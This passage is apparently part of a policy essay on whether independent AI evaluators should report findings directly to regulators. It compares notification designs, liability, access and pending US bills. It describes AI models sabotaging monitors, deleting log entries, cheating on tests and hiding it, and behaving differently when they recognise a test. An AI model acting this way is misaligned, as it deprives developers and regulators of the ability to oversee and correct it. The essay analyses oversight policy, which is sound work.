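| Wednesday, day 2 | Evaluator tells the developer | Evaluator tells the developer | Evaluator tells the developer and the regulator | Evaluator tells the developer and may tell the regulator |
| Friday, day 4 | Developer rejects the finding, and the evaluator can only argue | Developer rejects the finding, but still has until day 9 to act | Regulator can ask both sides for their evidence | Evaluator decides whether to take the dispute further |
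| Wednesday, day 9 | No further step | Deadline passes, and the evaluator reports to the developer's board | Regulator has known for a week | No deadline |
| Thursday, day 10 | No further step | Developer must notify the regulator | Regulator continues its inquiry | No deadline |
| Friday, day 11 | No further step | Evaluator notifies the regulator if the developer hasn't | Regulator continues its inquiry | No deadline |
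| Monday, day 21 (planned release) | Regulator may know nothing | Regulator has known for at least 10 days | Regulator has known for 19 days | Depends on the evaluator |

Most of the published contract terms amount to the first design. California's SB 53 wouldn't require an incident report in this case, because the evaluator designed its test to elicit deception and the law excludes results from such tests.

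The second design looks better or worse depending on what the developer does. If the developer had taken the model out of internal use on Friday and discovered that training had rewarded the model for hiding its failures, the evaluator would have had no reason to go to the regulator. The developer would have solved its own problem quickly and privately, but neither the regulator nor another company training its model the same way would have heard about it.

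The developer might also have been right to object. Suppose it shows on the following Monday that a bug in the evaluator's software, not the model, deleted the log entries and caused the faults. Under the second design, nobody outside the two organizations needs to know. If the evaluator had reported to both at once, the regulator would have had a false accusation of sabotage for five days, and the evaluator would have had to withdraw it.

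If evaluators had a right but no duty to report to regulators, they would have to decide whether a warning was worth the risk of losing their next contract. METR has acknowledged that its wish to keep good relations with companies has affected some of its choices. A duty would make the decision easier, because the evaluator could tell the developer that it was required to report. Britain's experience with bank auditors suggests that a right alone may not be enough.

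### Developers judging their own models

The main argument for direct reporting is that a developer has a stake in how it interprets a bad result. OpenAI could fix the two flaws CAISI found in a day, so it had little reason to dispute them. But the developer in the hypothetical case would have to delay a release or retrain the model, and its competitors would benefit from the delay.

Findings of this kind are also among the easiest to keep quiet. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm other people than incidents contained in their own systems. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but nobody outside the developer would notice a sabotaged monitor.

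Developers could respond by disclosing more themselves. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that in September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI proposed a framework for reporting incidents to the public, with third-party auditors for the more complex ones. A regulator would need fewer direct reports from evaluators if companies followed the framework faithfully, but it is voluntary. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill".

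Senator Richard Blumenthal evidently had doubts too. According to TechSpot, he asked Altman about restrictions on the independent investigators in a September 9 letter about the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading companies. Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, so it can afford to refuse developers' money, but it still needs access to their models.

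A duty to report would reduce this problem, since an evaluator that kept quiet to please a developer would be breaking the law. But it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a friendly evaluator. To address that, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

### Speed and patterns across companies

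Direct reporting would get information to a regulator sooner, by about nine days in the invented case. How much that helps depends on the regulator's powers. If the regulator can't restrict the model or demand records, it will mostly spend the extra days waiting for the developer.

Early notice would still help preserve evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems might start covering up their own misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any critical security system. The model in the invented case has already deleted a log entry, and the developer is still using it internally. A regulator notified on Wednesday could at least instruct the developer to keep copies of its logs where the model couldn't reach them.

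Speed matters much more when a model attacks someone outside the test. In that case the victim needs the warning before the regulator does, and a duty to notify a government office first could delay that warning if the office had to pass it on.

A more convincing argument for direct reporting is that evaluators can see patterns across companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Few organizations work with enough companies to compile such a list, and those that do are bound by a separate confidentiality agreement with each company.

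If evaluators at three companies each found a model sabotaging its monitor in 3 percent of runs, each developer might reasonably dismiss the result as a quirk of one test. Someone who read all three reports would suspect a shared cause, such as a training method all three companies use.

A regulator could see this pattern only if it also heard about the findings that developers handled well. Under the developer-first design it doesn't, because the countdown to notifying the regulator ends as soon as the developer acts. Lawmakers could correct that by having evaluators send the regulator a short summary of all serious findings every three months, including the resolved ones. The summary wouldn't need to describe how the model was trained.

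### False alarms, leaks and liability

Evaluators can be wrong about what they have seen, especially early on. One reason is that models often recognize tests and change their behavior. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed the model's reasoning that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such reasoning.

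A model that shows a behavior in 3 percent of test runs might show it more often in ordinary use, or the result might reflect a contrived setup that would never occur elsewhere. To find out which, the evaluator would have to edit the model's written reasoning in the middle of a task, which it can do only if the developer gives it that access. A regulator that received the finding immediately would therefore still need the developer's help to interpret it.

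This is a good reason to consult the developer early, but false alarms wouldn't necessarily overwhelm a regulator. If evaluators sent 40 reports a year, 30 of them were mistaken, and each took a specialist a week to check, the mistaken reports would take up 30 weeks of one person's time. A competent agency could handle that. False alarms could do more harm to a developer, particularly if its customers or investors heard about an unproven sabotage allegation.

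Reports to a regulator could also leak. A government office that collected detailed reports on every company's unreleased models would attract spies, and some officials would be tempted to talk to journalists. The law could reduce the harm by limiting the first notice to the name of the model, a description of the behavior, the date and a person to call. The regulator doesn't need the transcripts until it has decided to investigate, and it could then read them on the developer's premises.

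An evaluator that reported a finding to a regulator today could be sued for breach of contract. If the report delayed a major release, the developer might claim more in losses than a nonprofit could pay. American and British laws on auditors protect honest reports from such lawsuits, and an AI law could copy those protections almost word for word.

A reporting duty would also create the opposite risk, that evaluators could face lawsuits or fines for staying silent. METR's investigators needed an AI model to get through the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and could easily have overlooked something serious. The law could limit the duty to findings an evaluator has actually recognized. Otherwise, small evaluators might find the work too risky and leave it to large consulting firms with insurance.

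### Regulators that can't use what they hear

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, they say that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

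Without such a body, a duty to report would make evaluators break confidences for little benefit. Political interest in their reports may also be limited. According to Curi, the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself. One official told her that companies that think the situation is dire are free to slow down their own models.

Still, regulators are weak partly because they aren't told what evaluators find. An agency that never hears about sabotaged monitors has no reason to hire people who understand them. Lawmakers could start with direct reporting of a few kinds of finding and add more as the agency gained staff. That seems better than waiting until the agency is fully equipped before it receives any reports.

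### Whether developers would withdraw access

The most serious practical objection to direct reporting is that developers would stop giving evaluators access. A company that invites METR to examine its training records might reconsider if METR had to report everything alarming to a government. With less access, evaluators would have much less to report.

Events in September 2026 show how easily evaluators can lose voluntary access. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Days later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the companies would not give UK AISI access to the new models, although it had typically tested such models before release. Kelly relied on reporting by Politico, whose sources said that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold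 the models back until US authorities had tested them.

A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by the time the article was published.

Seven weeks earlier, UK AISI had published an embarrassing account of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The timing could suggest that this influenced Anthropic's decision, but nothing in the reporting links the two, and the White House's request covered OpenAI too. Kelly also notes that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. The reason for the first refusal is less clear, but the reporting doesn't link it to the incident either. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, since METR published a summary of its own predeployment evaluation of Opus 5.5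 on the day of the release.

The interruption doesn't seem to have lasted. In early December, UK AISI published results for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and said it had also tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

The September episode is therefore weak evidence that developers punish evaluators for reporting, and better evidence that an institute without legal powers can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. It also raises a problem for any reporting law, because governments may disagree about who should be told first. If British law had required an evaluator to send its findings about an American model to London, the White House would probably have objected to that evaluator's access too.

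The objection about access is much weaker where the law makes evaluation compulsory. An American company can't avoid section 10A by refusing to have an auditor, and a developer that had to admit an evaluator couldn't avoid a similar duty by refusing to admit one. Lawmakers who want direct reporting should therefore require access first, or at the same time. If they impose only the reporting duty, developers will have a new reason to keep evaluators out and will be free to do so.

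For findings from tests, the developer-first design seems the best of the four if the deadline is short and the regulator also gets summaries of resolved cases. It lets developers correct honest mistakes but doesn't let them hide a finding. When a model has attacked someone outside the test, there is much less to discuss with the developer first, and the evaluator should tell the victim, the developer and the regulator at once. Under either rule, evaluators should have a protected right to report sooner if they believe the developer is hiding evidence.

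Until developers are required to give evaluators access, the safest first step may be a protected right for evaluators to report to regulators, without a duty to do so. Such a right would have allowed ARC to warn a government in 2023. Developers would have less reason to fear routine reports than under a duty, though some would probably still object.

### What the evaluators told the Senate

Two evaluators had a chance to ask Congress for such changes on September 30, 2026, when METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation.

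Painter told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a larger effort by OpenAI's agents, which had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that those that joined the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

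According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Painter mainly asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them. Senator Andy Kim similarly said that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them. Public disclosure would inform regulators along with everyone else, but it would be a poor way to pass on the details of a jailbreak or an unresolved accusation.

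In March 2025, METR advised the federal government to prepare for the possibility of requiring developers to report large training runs and submit to external oversight of their safety plans.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring developers to accept embedded evaluators with employee-level access throughout a model's development. He also wanted developers to monitor their models more closely and keep the models' reasoning readable by humans. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn calls models that secretly work against their developers a new kind of insider threat.

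Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted the law to make companies disclose their incident logs and how they divide computing power between alignment research and other work. Press accounts of the hearing don't record any of the three witnesses asking for a duty on evaluators to notify a regulator. Hobbhahn's proposal is compatible with such a duty, since compulsory access would sensibly come first. But an embedded evaluator who had full access and nobody to report problems to would be in a very awkward position.

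### Bills and principles

Under most of the bills before Congress in late 2026, the government would get its information from developers or from its own tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But its reporting duty doesn't cover structured testing, so the officials with that power might never hear about the invented sabotage case.

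Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to CircleID, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models before deployment, and a developer could not deploy its model without supplying the required safety data. Government testers with that authority would be in a much better position than UK AISI was with GPT-5.5. They would still miss problems that appear only in a company's internal use, unless the law covered models before the company planned to deploy them.

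Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also argued that federal agencies, including the National Laboratories, must lead testing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework she released in October includes a federal testing role.

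Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced plans for the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other people's systems. The bill could make evaluators' warnings much more influential, because a written warning would be evidence that the company knew about the danger. For the same reason, a cautious legal department might ask evaluators to put less in writing, so a liability law would work better alongside a duty that evaluators can't negotiate away.

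The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the auditor model. Its licensed verification organizations would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, and the largest developers couldn't avoid the duty by going without a verifier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill partly because it would create a market for safety experts outside the companies. But the threshold for referral is very high. A model that sabotages a monitor in 3 percent of tests is worrying, but few experts would call it an imminent catastrophic risk, so the verifier in the invented case would probably have nothing to refer. A second, lower threshold with a longer deadline, similar to section 10A, would cover such findings.

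*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests. Democrats will hold the majority in the Congress that begins in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that at least one technology industry coalition hopes this will bring more attention to consumer protection.

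Making access for embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei's principles for legislation propose, would remove the main practical objection to a reporting duty. His September essay does not specify who would receive the evaluators' incident reports, so legislators who adopt the principle will have to name a recipient. If they name only the developer, an evaluator with guaranteed access could see a company ignore a sabotaged monitor and still need the company's permission to tell the government.
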